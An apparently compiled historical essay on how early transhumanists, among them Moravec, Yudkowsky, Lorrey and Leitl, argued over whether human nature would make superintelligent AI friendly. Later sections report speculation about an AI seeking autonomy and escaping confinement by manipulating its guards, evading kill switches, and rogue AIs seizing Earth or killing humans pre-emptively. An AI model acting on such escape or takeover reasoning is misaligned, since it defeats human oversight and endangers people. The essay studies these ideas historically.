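# Early transhumanist arguments that human nature would make AI friendly, and what became of them

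## Who were the early transhumanists, and what did they mean by friendly AI?

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds. From the early 1990s to the mid-2010s, some transhumanists argued over how an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than its makers would treat people. Several expected it to treat them well, for reasons based on human nature. They thought the machine might pick up its makers' feelings, grow up among people as a child does, start out as a copy of somebody's brain, or want trade and a good reputation as people do. Others thought the optimists misunderstood what machines are like. The optimists never shared a single set of beliefs, and many also relied on law or careful engineering.

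### The Extropians and their offshoots

Much of the early argument took place among the Extropians, a Californian movement around the philosopher Max More. More and a friend who wrote as Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, puts the print run at 50 copies. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. An email list followed in 1991, and in 1992 the two men founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, thinks the email list may have been the most important thing connected with the Institute, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He remembers Anders Sandberg, Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson as being among the list's more thoughtful regulars.

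The Institute's first conference ran from 30 April to 1 May 1994 at a Sheraton hotel in Sunnyvale. In *PARTY: Pre-Extro I conference party*, Whitaker (1994) invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to a party at a house in Cupertino the night before. The proceedings include *The Age of Robots* by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994).

The movement had a strong libertarian tendency. A newspaper cover story by McClellan (1995), *The Tomorrow People*, introduced the Extropians to British readers as libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. Goertzel estimated, from acquaintance and reading rather than a count, that the vast majority wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. These politics may help explain why some members looked to markets and voluntary dealings to restrain machines.

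The leading figures disagreed sharply about what would happen to ordinary humans. Max More wrote that his ideal posthuman would "exude benevolence". Hans Moravec told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Ben Goertzel thought Moravec was partly playing devil's advocate, but still found the two attitudes hard to reconcile.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the youngest of the well-known members, wanted to build what the others were discussing. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) opened a separate email list for people with practical projects. He called the Extropians list its parent and sent philosophy, ethics and morality back there as off-topic. Discussion on the new list led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the Institute's founding to July 2000 and the first message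 on SL4, another of Yudkowsky's lists, to 6 February of that year. "SL4" stood for "Shock Level Four", his label for the most startling class of future technology. A member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, recalls that an important topic on SL4 was whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The memoir's author came to agree with him, but adds that some members never did.

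### The vocabulary

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the Extropians their central term, the Singularity, which is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable by earlier standards. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Vinge borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place at which a smooth, simple model fails. He did not mean that anything would become infinite.

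A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good explained how one might arise quickly. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky proposed to start one with a seed AI, a program of moderate intelligence that can repeatedly rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. Its programmers write only the first version, so if they want the final version to be kind, the kindness has to survive every rewrite in between.

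Uploading is a different route to a machine mind. As Bostrom describes it, technicians first scan a particular brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. From the scan they reconstruct its network of neurons and combine that with computer models of each type of neuron. Then they run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If this works, the result is an upload, a software copy with the original person's memory and personality.

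Evolved social motives are drives that natural selection built into humans, such as parental love, gratitude, resentment and the wish for status. Anthropomorphism is the habit of predicting how a non-human mind will behave by assuming that it has human motives. People anthropomorphise a robot when they fear it will resent its servitude, and just as much when they trust it to be grateful to its builder.

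In everyday English, a friendly AI is one that treats people well, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky's capitalised "Friendly AI" has a narrower meaning, an AI whose goals are benevolent towards people. A machine that behaved well only because it feared the police would be friendly in the everyday sense while the fear lasted, but not in Yudkowsky's sense. He also meant something engineers would have to build on purpose, whereas several of his contemporaries were forecasting how machines would turn out anyway. The underlying wish was older than his term. The history *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Good in 1959 on the importance of giving such machines "the aim of serving human beings", and dates Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* to 2001. According to the SL4 memoir, Yudkowsky had talked about building Friendly AI since about the time the SL4 list started, and his meaning became clearer only over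 time.

### Four arguments from human nature, and one from intelligence

The optimists gave four main reasons for expecting human motives, or something that would do the same work, in a machine:

- People will build AI out of their own knowledge and culture, so it will inherit their feelings and values; "the robots will love us" is how the opening of a magazine profile by Platt, *Superhumanism*, sums up Moravec's confidence.
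- People can bring up a young AI as they bring up a child, and it will learn to care about those who raised it.
- The first superintelligence will be an upload or an enhanced human being, so it will have human sympathies from the start.
- An AI will have to live among others, and its need for trade, a good reputation or status will make decent behaviour pay.

The argument from social incentives relies least on machines having human feelings. A completely selfish machine might still trade, though it would hardly care about status unless it had something like the human desire for it.

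Some early transhumanists also made a fifth claim, which does not depend on human nature. They held that a sufficiently intelligent mind will work out what is good and act on it, whoever made it. Yudkowsky, who later became known for Friendly AI, defended a version of this claim in 1998, two years before SL4. He wrote that superintelligent beings would be better able than humans to deduce the ultimate good and more likely to be influenced by it. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity, and he called it a "hideously bad idea" to program an AI with arbitrary goals, that is, goals its makers had simply chosen. Evidence against the four arguments from human nature would not have changed his mind, since he did not expect the machine to have parental love or gratitude.

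### The discussion of September 1998

The best single record of how the early transhumanists reasoned is a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised because he thought discussion of the Singularity wandered too much to be examined properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited to comment. Moravec, Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky were invited but did not take part. Thirteen others commented, and Vinge answered them. On 17 August, before Vinge had finished his answers, Hanson (1998) opened the discussion to the whole Extropians list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. The open debate ran from 6 to 20 September.

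Most of the quarrel was over Vinge's suggestion that posthumans (beings far beyond present human abilities) would be as hard for us to understand as we are for goldfish. Anyone who fully accepted this had no grounds to predict whether a superintelligence would be kind or cruel. Bostrom, one of the thirteen, argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to steer it.

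Members of the list had been debating related questions since July. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, objected that the comparison with ants implied a terrible failure of the sciences of mind, which had already developed many concepts for describing minds in general. Leitl (1998) disagreed the same day in *Re: The Singularity*, a reply to another member, Damien R. Sullivan. Leitl argued that insects perceive vastly more than viroids (infectious scraps of genetic material) do, and that it seemed presumptuous to rule out a similar step above the "bipedal ape".

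Finney's view lay between the two. He wrote that an insect does not understand people in our sense, but it has a working model of its world, which includes people. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, and this model works because some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches benefit greatly from us without understanding our inner lives. By the same reasoning, people might get a few simple things right about posthumans while missing nearly everything about how they think.

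Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 8 September in *Re: Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?* He reduced the matter to three questions: whether superintelligences will still care about efficiency, and so have a use for the atoms we are made of; whether they will consider humans valuable; and, if they do, whether they will upgrade us by force. In his account, if they want the atoms and do not value us, "we're dead". If they want the atoms and do value us, they will either turn us into beings like themselves or keep us human forever, whichever takes fewer resources. If they value us, we become like them if they believe in forced upgrades and carry on until we grow up if they do not. If they neither need our atoms nor care about us, they probably leave us alone or give us whatever computing capacity we want. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said that they changed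 from month to month.

Among the other participants, Bostrom denied that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt against its makers' purposes for a worthier goal. He argued that this tendency was at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into park benches, and that this was implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build one like that. He expected a superintelligence to have its builders' values unless they made a serious mistake. This was a kind of optimism that rested on the builders' competence and good intentions. The novelist David Brin asked whether people could design their successors to think of themselves as human. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, doubted that great intelligence entailed a wish to dominate ("Feynman never ran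 for President") and suggested that machines might not compete with people for the same resources.

Max More expected a "Surge" rather than Vinge's Singularity. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of humans and companies before it could change very much, and that it would mostly have to work at their pace. When the novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point, Vinge replied that such beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on the people they left behind. Neither side could test its view, and much of the hope placed in trade depends on whether a superintelligence would need people.

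The debate ended without agreement. On 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* that Vinge meant "qualitatively less understandable", not literally "unknowable". Nine days later he gave up on his plan for a focused discussion because he had concluded that Vinge's idea amounted to little more than big changes once superhumans arrive. Yudkowsky posted a parody in the English of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it", so that the mathematician sees models break down and the economist sees another revolution at a knowable pace. Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the outstanding questions by flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would not uplift human beings, but that whether it would leave them entirely alone was still uncertain.

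### The archives as evidence

Until 1996 the Extropians' mailing list was private, and subscribers needed a poster's permission to forward a message. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, concluded that anything of value on it was "essentially lost". The public archive begins with a new list in the summer of 1996. *AI Risk & Opportunity* puts the end of the private period at 1998, but its author conceded that the year was probably wrong after a reader pointed to posts from 1996 and 1997. For the years around the first conference, historians therefore have to rely mainly on the proceedings, scattered forwarded messages and the magazine. An enthusiast who posts as Deku-shrub has recovered most of the magazine's issues from 1988 to 1996.

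From mid-1996 onwards, the record shows clearly who wrote what, and usually when. Dates need some care because some senders' clocks were plainly wrong. The archive's index for August 2000, headed *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages dated from 1996 to 2036. A second copy of a message often helps in checking its date. Hanson (1998), *Singularity: Vinge responds*, in which Hanson gives up on a focused debate, has the same time to the second in two separate collections.

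Nobody can recover how many readers agreed with these arguments. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports about 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, but this counts only people who wrote. A mid-1994 summary of the list's own statistics, which NetSurfer (1994) forwarded to another list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, shows 24 messages from 21 posters and no figure for subscribers. Yudkowsky saw the difficulty when he set up his own list in 1999, and asked members to take a poll and find at least 80% support before they spoke for "Singularitarians" in general. Some of the arguments are also missing. In September 1998, he told the Extropians list that there was an excellent case on both sides of whether superintelligences would value humans, but added that he was "not going to bother mentioning" it.

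## Why did some expect machines to inherit human feelings from their makers?

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that people have both biological heredity, which parents pass on in DNA, and cultural heredity, which passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. He thought culture already held far more information than our genes and was changing much faster. In his view, a fully intelligent robot would mark the point at which culture could continue without biology. Since these machines were "learning our skills, sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values", he thought we could regard them as our offspring, "the children of our minds". He had already used the idea for the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*.

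Moravec's comparison of robots to children was partly a prediction about what robots would value and partly advice on how to feel when they replaced us. When Platt objected in 1995 that the machines would bring about our demise, Moravec answered that he did not consider it a demise, any more than a new generation of children means extinction for the adults before them. The comparison is incomplete as a prediction, because a human child gets much of its capacity for affection through DNA, and Moravec's robots have none. He expected our biological heritage to survive "safely stored in libraries at least", where it would matter much less than before. His own division between cultural and biological heritage therefore implies that the robots would inherit our culture without most of our evolved social motives.

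Inheritance plays little part in Moravec's account of how a robot comes to like or dislike things. The robots he expected between 2010 and 2020 would have several ways of doing each step of a task, each with a number for how desirable it was. "Pain" programs would detect trouble, such as collisions, and lower the numbers for whatever the robot had just done. "Pleasure" programs would raise them when a job went well or the batteries were full. A robot that kept banging its elbow while chopping beef would gradually switch to chopping with the other hand.

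Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, called these programs "conditioning modules" and wrote that they define a robot's likes and dislikes. Whoever writes the modules therefore largely decides what the robot cares about. He told Platt much the same about household robots. One generation would have its owner's best interests at heart "because that's how it's programmed". The next would explain to its owner why some plan was a bad idea "because it loves you", though the manufacturer would have installed that love.

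### Customers, taxes and contented servants

Moravec's *The Age of Robots*, written in June 1993, ten months before the Extropy Institute's first conference, contains his fullest account of why people would be safe. He expected robots with general human competence by about 2040. They would take over all the necessary work, and the public would live on taxes from fully automated companies. Governments would pay this money out as pensions, starting at an age they would gradually lower towards birth. Human voters' main job would be to make sure the robot companies kept paying their taxes.

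Some of the controls he described were ordinary. A company with no human staff would still have to earn its income from choosy human customers, and tax would be its biggest expense. The authorities could fine, restrict or dissolve it. Robots would not vote, because he saw no precedent or motive for letting them.

Moravec had few qualms about keeping even far superior machines in bondage. He argued that enslaving a human being takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance because servitude conflicts with the slave's inherited needs. Builders can avoid this by making a robot that enjoys the role. He cited the worker castes of social insects and "self-sacrificing mothers of all species" as examples from nature.

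The examples do support a modest claim, which is that a creature can serve others without any struggle against its own wishes. They do not show that robots will turn out like that. Natural selection produced worker bees and devoted mothers because both help relatives who carry many of the same genes. Nothing comparable would favour a robot that gives itself up for a human, unless people deliberately arranged it. Moravec intended that they should. (The family relationship has also changed along the way. In 1991 the robots were our children, and here they are closer to being our mothers.)

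Moravec imagined building the law into a robot company's mind. Immensely powerful reasoning and simulation modules would work out plans, and much simpler conditioning modules would score the possible outcomes as good or bad. Legislators would control the conditioning modules and could require an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional "Laws of Robotics", perhaps the entire body of corporate law, including human rights and anti-trust provisions, with weightings to settle conflicts. Companies built this way would have "no desire to cheat", and would even be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

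Moravec did not expect the first version of the laws to work. The companies might interpret them creatively, so the laws would need a period of tuning. Accident or human malice might still produce a rogue with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. He proposed "police" clauses to guard against this, under which law-abiding companies would jointly suppress an outlaw by refusing it services or by force. Overgrown companies would have to split into competitors. Platt said that this was a second set of rules for machines that broke the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. Everything would depend on how people made it, and he thought writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

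He relied on customers' choices to discipline the companies, but he also expected the superintelligences to manipulate people with subtle cues and nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Companies that compete to please people will develop increasingly accurate models of human psychology and act on them. He did not treat this as a weakness in his argument, although the people being manipulated would be both the customers and the voters who set the taxes and approve the built-in laws.

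Moravec confined all of this to Earth. He described freely compounding superintelligence as "too dangerous for Earth" and wanted it kept off the planet. He would let people improve their biology within broad human bounds. Anyone who went further, for example by converting to a robot body, would have to give up legal standing as a human, along with the vote, the subsidised income and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a comfortable homestead in space.

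Moravec called these emigrants "Exes", a term that also covered company divisions in space whose parent firms had failed. Such a division's built-in laws would rarely apply to the situations it met, and they would matter less and less as it redesigned itself with no human voters to direct it. Moravec guessed that ex-humans would mostly stay decent and that a reputation for decency would benefit them, a hope that belongs with the arguments about trade. He also wrote that an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and that this might routinely happen to humans who left Earth too late.

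In the 1995 interview, Moravec told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want the planet, that he did not think humanity would last long after that, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". The machines would remember us as their ancestors and might re-create us in simulation. So the affectionate robots belong to a few comfortable decades around the middle of this century, when people are protected mainly by conditioning and law. The idea of inheritance matters mostly after that, as a reason not to mind being replaced. Some readers objected strongly, and Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

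### Lorrey and Yudkowsky, September 2000

Six years after the conference, some Extropians argued over a more direct version of the idea, that a machine would have human motives simply because humans had made it. Their thread, "Why would AI want to be friendly?", grew out of another congratulating "Brian" and "Eli". Eli was Yudkowsky, who by then signed himself as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute.

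A member who posted as Zero Powers did not fear a malignant machine like the Blight in one of Vinge's novels, but could not see why a superintelligence would care about our "puny, little problems". On 5 September another member, xgl, agreed that there was no reason to expect anything like gratitude, since an engineered mind would have had "no parents, no siblings, no competition, no breast-feeding".

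In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Lorrey (2000) disagreed with xgl about the history, arguing that a superintelligence developed by humans would be a product of millions of years of evolution. He expected it to soon understand that it owed its existence to its creators and that, like a child or an adolescent, it was living a constrained life and needed more of their help to become independent. It would pick up market principles and offer to solve people's problems to earn more processing power and autonomy. If one turned out to be a psychopath, he thought, proper oversight systems should quickly put it down.

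Yudkowsky answered 32 minutes later, taking the message more or less line by line. On evolution, he wrote that the AI would be the causal result of beings whom evolution had shaped, and that nobody could automatically conclude from this that it would share their behaviour. He was right. "Product of evolution" can mean that a thing's makers evolved, or that the thing itself has evolved traits, and Lorrey had shown only the first. A pocket calculator also comes from evolved makers, and nobody expects it to be grateful. (The critics' fuller case, about the particular history that produced human motives, comes in the next section.)

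Yudkowsky did not comment on the claim that the AI would know it owed its existence to people, perhaps because xgl had already dismissed gratitude. The claim is probably true, since an intelligent program could easily find out who wrote it. But Lorrey never explained why this knowledge would make the machine want to do anything in return. A person who learns of a debt may feel obliged to repay it because people already have feelings about debts.

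On the question of adolescence, Yudkowsky pointed out that Lorrey was assuming an inbuilt desire for independence and had not said how it would get into a seed AI. Lorrey replied that any higher intelligence would be curious, citing dolphins and apes as well as humans. He argued that it would sooner or later reach the limits of its "jar" and want to get out. "You just cited a bunch of evolved organisms," Yudkowsky wrote. "Non sequitur." This is a fair criticism of the sample, because every animal on Lorrey's list got its curiosity from natural selection.

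A seed AI without human feelings might still not accept confinement. That evening Yudkowsky himself said that an AI would seek knowledge in order to grant human wishes better, without needing to take pleasure in discovery. The same reasoning applies to processing power and freedom of action, which are useful for almost any purpose. Lorrey could have used this reasoning, without mentioning dolphins, to defend his prediction that the AI would want more autonomy, but it would not have supported his prediction that the AI would be friendly. When Yudkowsky later repeated that curiosity makes an AI more efficient at being Friendly, Zero Powers replied that it would make an unfriendly one more efficient too.

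Yudkowsky's weakest reply was to call the step about markets "seriously over-anthropomorphic" without giving a reason. An agent doesn't need human feelings to trade, and a seed AI short of processors might well find trade useful. But Lorrey's bargain gives the AI a reason to be helpful only as long as people control something it needs, and Lorrey expected that period to end in independence.

The two men argued longest about oversight. Yudkowsky held that oversight was impossible unless the overseers were more intelligent than the seed AI, and that nobody could put down a superintelligence "like some kind of wounded pet". Lorrey replied that operating a kill switch takes very little intelligence, provided that the AI runs on a network which people can physically separate from the internet. Yudkowsky thought that even a single line of text on a monitor in a locked and guarded laboratory gave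 the AI a way out, because it could manipulate the guards who read it. Lorrey had a point that a simple device can stop an intelligent machine, but somebody still has to decide to use it, and Yudkowsky argued that the AI might be able to influence that person. Neither had any evidence about whether an AI would succeed in doing so.

Yudkowsky argued against trying to control an AI, writing that nobody can build a friendly one without being its friend, because an adversarial attitude will lead the builder to design it badly. He thought a properly designed AI could be relied on to recover from its programmers' mistakes. He said that one does not do "research" in this area but "gets it right the first time". Lorrey objected that he had plenty of friends he would not trust with his car or guns, and that this did not make them his adversaries. He added that one does not give a three-year-old the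 controls to nuclear bombs. Yudkowsky replied, "Mikey, we don't have a choice," but did not address the examples of the car and the guns.

Zero Powers thought Yudkowsky was making the same mistake he had found in others. Powers argued that friendship and reciprocation are evolved human social constructs, and asked why an AI would return its builders' friendship. He also asked whether anybody could teach a machine about friendship without teaching it about enmity. Yudkowsky denied that the AI would reciprocate anything. He said that builders who feel friendly towards an AI will want to tell it the truth and help it understand, and he believed that a coherent mind needs this from them. He admitted that he was not being clear and said he had no time to be clearer. His explanation answers the first question, though it makes his earlier talk of an AI that "is one's friend" rather misleading. He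 did not address the second question.

### Copied minds and human knowledge

In his second message, Lorrey fell back on a better argument than the one he started with. He accepted that Yudkowsky's objection would hold for an AI designed from nothing, but he did not expect anyone to build one that way. He predicted that programmers would base the first superintelligence largely on processes in the human mind, because the mind is the one example known to work and because programmers hate to start from the ground up "when existing code is already present". He also argued that a seed AI's only sources of information would be those of human civilisation, so it would show strongly human characteristics at least until some point. These might or might not fade as its knowledge outgrew ours.

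Yudkowsky replied to the point about copying that he used a lot of what he had learned from looking at the human mind, but not blindly. "The observer-biased stuff isn't exactly subtle," he wrote, meaning the beliefs and goals that favour whoever holds them. But he was describing his own plans, while Lorrey had been predicting what programmers in general would do. Yudkowsky also assumed that a programmer can pick out the self-serving parts of human thought and leave the rest working, which nobody had done. If he was right about that, Lorrey's hope is weakened too, because a programmer who can leave out selfishness can also leave out affection. A kind machine would then depend on somebody's choice again.

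Yudkowsky's reply did not address Lorrey's point about the AI's sources of information. The obvious answer was that an AI might study human feelings with detachment, just as a biologist can learn everything about how wolves live without coming to want what wolves want. But a biologist starts out with a complete set of human motives, whereas Lorrey was talking about a mind that was still growing and would build itself out of whatever it was given. In 2000 nobody could say whether an AI would be more like the biologist or the growing mind. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, later made it possible to examine the question.

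How reassuring the fallback is depends partly on how fast the AI develops. By the following day Lorrey had accepted, in a passage that Brent Allsop quoted back to him, that the AI would develop at its own accelerating rate while most of civilisation continued at a biological or slightly augmented pace. That would make the humanlike stage short by human standards. Later in the month, however, Lorrey said he was betting on a slow Singularity, in which people spend a long time augmenting their own minds before any machine or upload overtakes them. In that case, the people around the young AI would at least be much more intelligent than people are now.

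### Why human motives might make a machine hostile

Lorrey thought humanlike characteristics were good news. Zero Powers had used the same method of prediction and reached a gloomier conclusion. He had imagined being the superintelligence himself and decided that he would probably think humans unworthy of his time. He would also feel that they were trying to exploit him by making him work on their small problems when he could be exploring "the fascinating great beyond".

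Yudkowsky answered, "That is how *you* would feel." Humans resent exploitation because evolution gave them elaborate mechanisms for detecting cheats, which were an advantage in their ancestral environment. He made the same objection to Lorrey two hours later. Lorrey's and Zero Powers's predictions also undermine each other. People are grateful to their parents and rebel against them, often in the same year, so anyone who expects an AI to go through adolescence should expect both.

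Yudkowsky then predicted that if all ultimate goals are arbitrary, the superintelligence should do what we ask "for lack of anything better to do". Taken literally, this describes a bored person, since a machine with no goals would have no more reason to obey than to do anything else. He put it better the next day, when he explained that the AI should keep its programmers' initial suggestions until it had a superior alternative, and that lacking an ultimate justification would not be enough to drop them. He also said that if an objective morality exists, the AI will discard those suggestions anyway. Zero Powers took this as an admission that there was little assurance of a friendly AI in the end.

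Zero Powers wondered whether a superhuman AI would ask if it was fair for "these ignorant humans" to give it orders, and whether it would read Ayn Rand, the novelist of rational selfishness, and be persuaded. xgl replied that self-interest is an evolved adaptation and that fairness is mostly a human concept. Yudkowsky remarked that an AI would not suffer over the pointlessness of existence because it would lack the hardware to do so. Zero Powers had a good answer. He wrote that our hardware is much like that of monkeys, which do not seem to be tormented by pointlessness, so the torment must be in the software. If some human troubles do come from what people learn rather than how their brains are built, an AI that learned everything from human civilisation might pick them up. Lorrey's best point rests on the same assumption but implies a very different kind of machine.

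Jon Reeves asked why an AI would want to be unfriendly. He argued that exterminating or enslaving several billion people would take much time and energy, and he thought most intelligent beings valued diversity. Yudkowsky agreed that the machine would have no motive for malice. He still worried, as he had in 1998, that it might use humans as material, or "for spare parts" as he now put it. He replied that Reeves could only mean most humans when he spoke of "most" intelligent beings, and he doubted that even most humans valued diversity. A goal of being friendly to humans, he wrote, would appear in an AI only "because the programming team put it there."

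### Leitl's objections, and some replies to him

Eugene Leitl accepted more of Lorrey's premise than Yudkowsky did, and was more frightened. He could see only two routes to a robust AI. One was to reproduce the brain's development in a machine, and the other was to breed programs by evolutionary methods. He did not believe that humans could write a superintelligence explicitly, so he expected the machine to have something like a natural history. This did not reassure him, because humans, he wrote, are intelligent and are also the biggest predators and "inflictors of agony" on the planet. On this view, the first superintelligence could resemble us, as Lorrey predicted, and still be dangerous.

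Leitl also doubted that a superintelligence would bargain with us for long. Cooperation develops among agents who recognise each other, deal with each other repeatedly and benefit from it. Leitl thought a superintelligence would gain about as much from us as we do from an ant colony three streets away.

J. R. Molloy proposed giving AIs an evolutionary history that would make them friendly. Developers could copy AIs by the million, let them compete to reproduce, and terminate any that seemed unfriendly. After many generations, the survivors would have docility in their genetic code. Molloy admitted he didn't know much about programming such a machine, but he expected many stages of development below the human level and thought people could weed out bad prototypes at any of them. Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs and certify that none would turn hostile in any possible situation.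 He thought that a useful AI running in large enough numbers for long enough would either reveal a hidden malignant tendency or mutate into something dangerous. He added that the population's friendliness hardly mattered anyway, because the first AI to start improving itself would wipe out its competitors. "Socialize a god" was his comment on the plan to bring AIs up to be sociable.

Leitl, who was quicker than anyone else in the thread to say exactly what the machines would do, predicted that rogue AIs in the global network would probably kill everybody, "just to be on the safe side". He said he would do the same if he were a threatened nonhuman with no evolved empathy for the other side. Samantha Atkins asked why they would bother. She argued that programs that could improve themselves would soon be so entangled with human systems that humans could not kill them without killing themselves,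 and that for some time humans would know things the programs did not. She also asked why the programs should not develop some compassion for another intelligent species, and whether Leitl believed that logic ruled it out.

Leitl's rogue AIs had lost the human capacity for sympathy but kept the human habit of striking first when afraid, and he gave no reason why one would vanish and the other survive. Atkins had shown only that compassion was possible, which is not enough reason to expect it. Molloy asked, "Now who's anthropomorphizing?" when Leitl went on to describe the first AI spreading mutated copies of itself through the network by a kind of sexual reproduction.

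## Why did critics say that evolved motives would not appear in a machine?

Yudkowsky's replies to Lorrey were short and hurried, but nine months later he set out the objection at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He argued that human motives are "complex functional adaptations", meaning mechanisms with many parts that natural selection assembled because together they did something useful. He wrote that these do not appear in source code on their own, any more than pizzas start growing on palm trees. By this argument, a program would feel gratitude only if something had put it there.

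The line about pizzas is only an assertion without an explanation of what it takes to make a motive. Yudkowsky gave more of the biology in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes.

### How natural selection builds a complicated motive

In an August 2006 draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) asks the reader to imagine a biological trait that needs ten genes to work. If half the population has each gene, independently of the others, only one individual in 1,024 has the full set. A gene that is useful only alongside the other nine gives its carrier almost no advantage while the full set is that rare. Selection therefore has to work in stages, with each new part spreading only once the parts it depends on are common. By the end, nearly every member of the species has all the parts, which is why one robin may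 have smoother feathers than another although both have wings.

Yudkowsky thought the same was true of emotions. He cited research that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. People forget about such traits because everyone has them. An anthropologist would not think it news that a newly discovered tribe tells stories, for example. The only powerful intelligences our ancestors met were other humans, whose behavior they could predict fairly well by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This method gives wrong answers about a mind with a different history, and the person using it gets no sign of the error.

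To show that people do this without noticing, Yudkowsky described a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once, but when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they tended to put God in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake somewhat less often. The experiment was about location and attention rather than motives, so it supports Yudkowsky's point about the habit but is not evidence of what an AI would want.

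Yudkowsky's favourite example came from the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. Yudkowsky imagined the artist replying that the insect would soon notice that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell, and would re-engineer itself to prefer it. But an insect that likes shells has no reason to want that change. Lorrey's step from knowing about a debt to wanting to repay it was similar. Both arguments look neutral but rely on a human preference introduced partway through.

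The argument from genes leaves open how much of human kindness depends on inherited mechanisms. Yudkowsky relied heavily on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, and other psychologists dispute their view of the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms. If people learn much of their decency from those around them, a machine might need fewer built-in mechanisms to acquire it. A cat that grows up in the same house as a child does not learn to keep promises, so the machine would presumably still need some.

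### What kin selection and reciprocity require

Biologists have two standard rules for when natural selection favours helping others, and these rules make it easier to see what a designed program lacks.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the rule for relatives in 1964. A gene that makes its carriers help their kin will spread when

relatedness × benefit > cost.

The benefit is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and the cost is the number the helper loses. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the relative has the same gene by common descent, which is 0.5 for full siblings. Suppose an act of help gives a sibling three extra offspring and leaves the helper with one fewer. The gene spreads because 0.5 × 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1. For a first cousin, relatedness is 0.125 and the product is 0.375, which is less than 1, so selection works against the same act.

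An AI shares no genes with its programmers, so its relatedness to them is zero and no benefit to them, however large, would satisfy the rule. A more basic problem is that the rule describes what happens to genes in a breeding population over many generations, and a program written by a team has no such ancestors. This reasoning underlies xgl's remark in September 2000 that an engineered mind would have had no parents and no siblings. If somebody let programs copy themselves and compete for computers, exact copies would have a relatedness of 1, and selection would favour programs that helped their own copies whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. Such programs might become devoted to one another, but the rule gives no reason to expect that they would extend this to humans.

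Unrelated people help each other too, and the usual explanation is that they expect to meet again. Suppose that each favour costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver, and that after every exchange there is a chance *w* of another. One partner plays Tit for Tat, a strategy that Robert Axelrod and Hamilton made famous, which means helping the first time and then copying whatever the other did last. Someone who always helps this partner gains *b* − *c* per exchange. The expected number of exchanges is 1/(1 − *w*), so the total is (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). Someone who always cheats gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping is the better policy when

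(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose a helper gives up 1 unit to do a favour worth 3 to the recipient. Helping is better than cheating only if the chance of meeting again is more than one third. If the chance is one half, the helper can expect 4 units and the cheat 3. If it is one quarter, the helper can expect only about 2.7, so cheating is better.

Over many generations, this kind of advantage could favour people who felt grateful for help and angry at cheats, even if they never calculated anything. A program without that ancestry does not inherit those feelings, but it can still calculate the advantage. Yudkowsky thought that any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover the value of alliances with its approximate equals, even if it wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake or its ultimate goal was to exterminate humanity.

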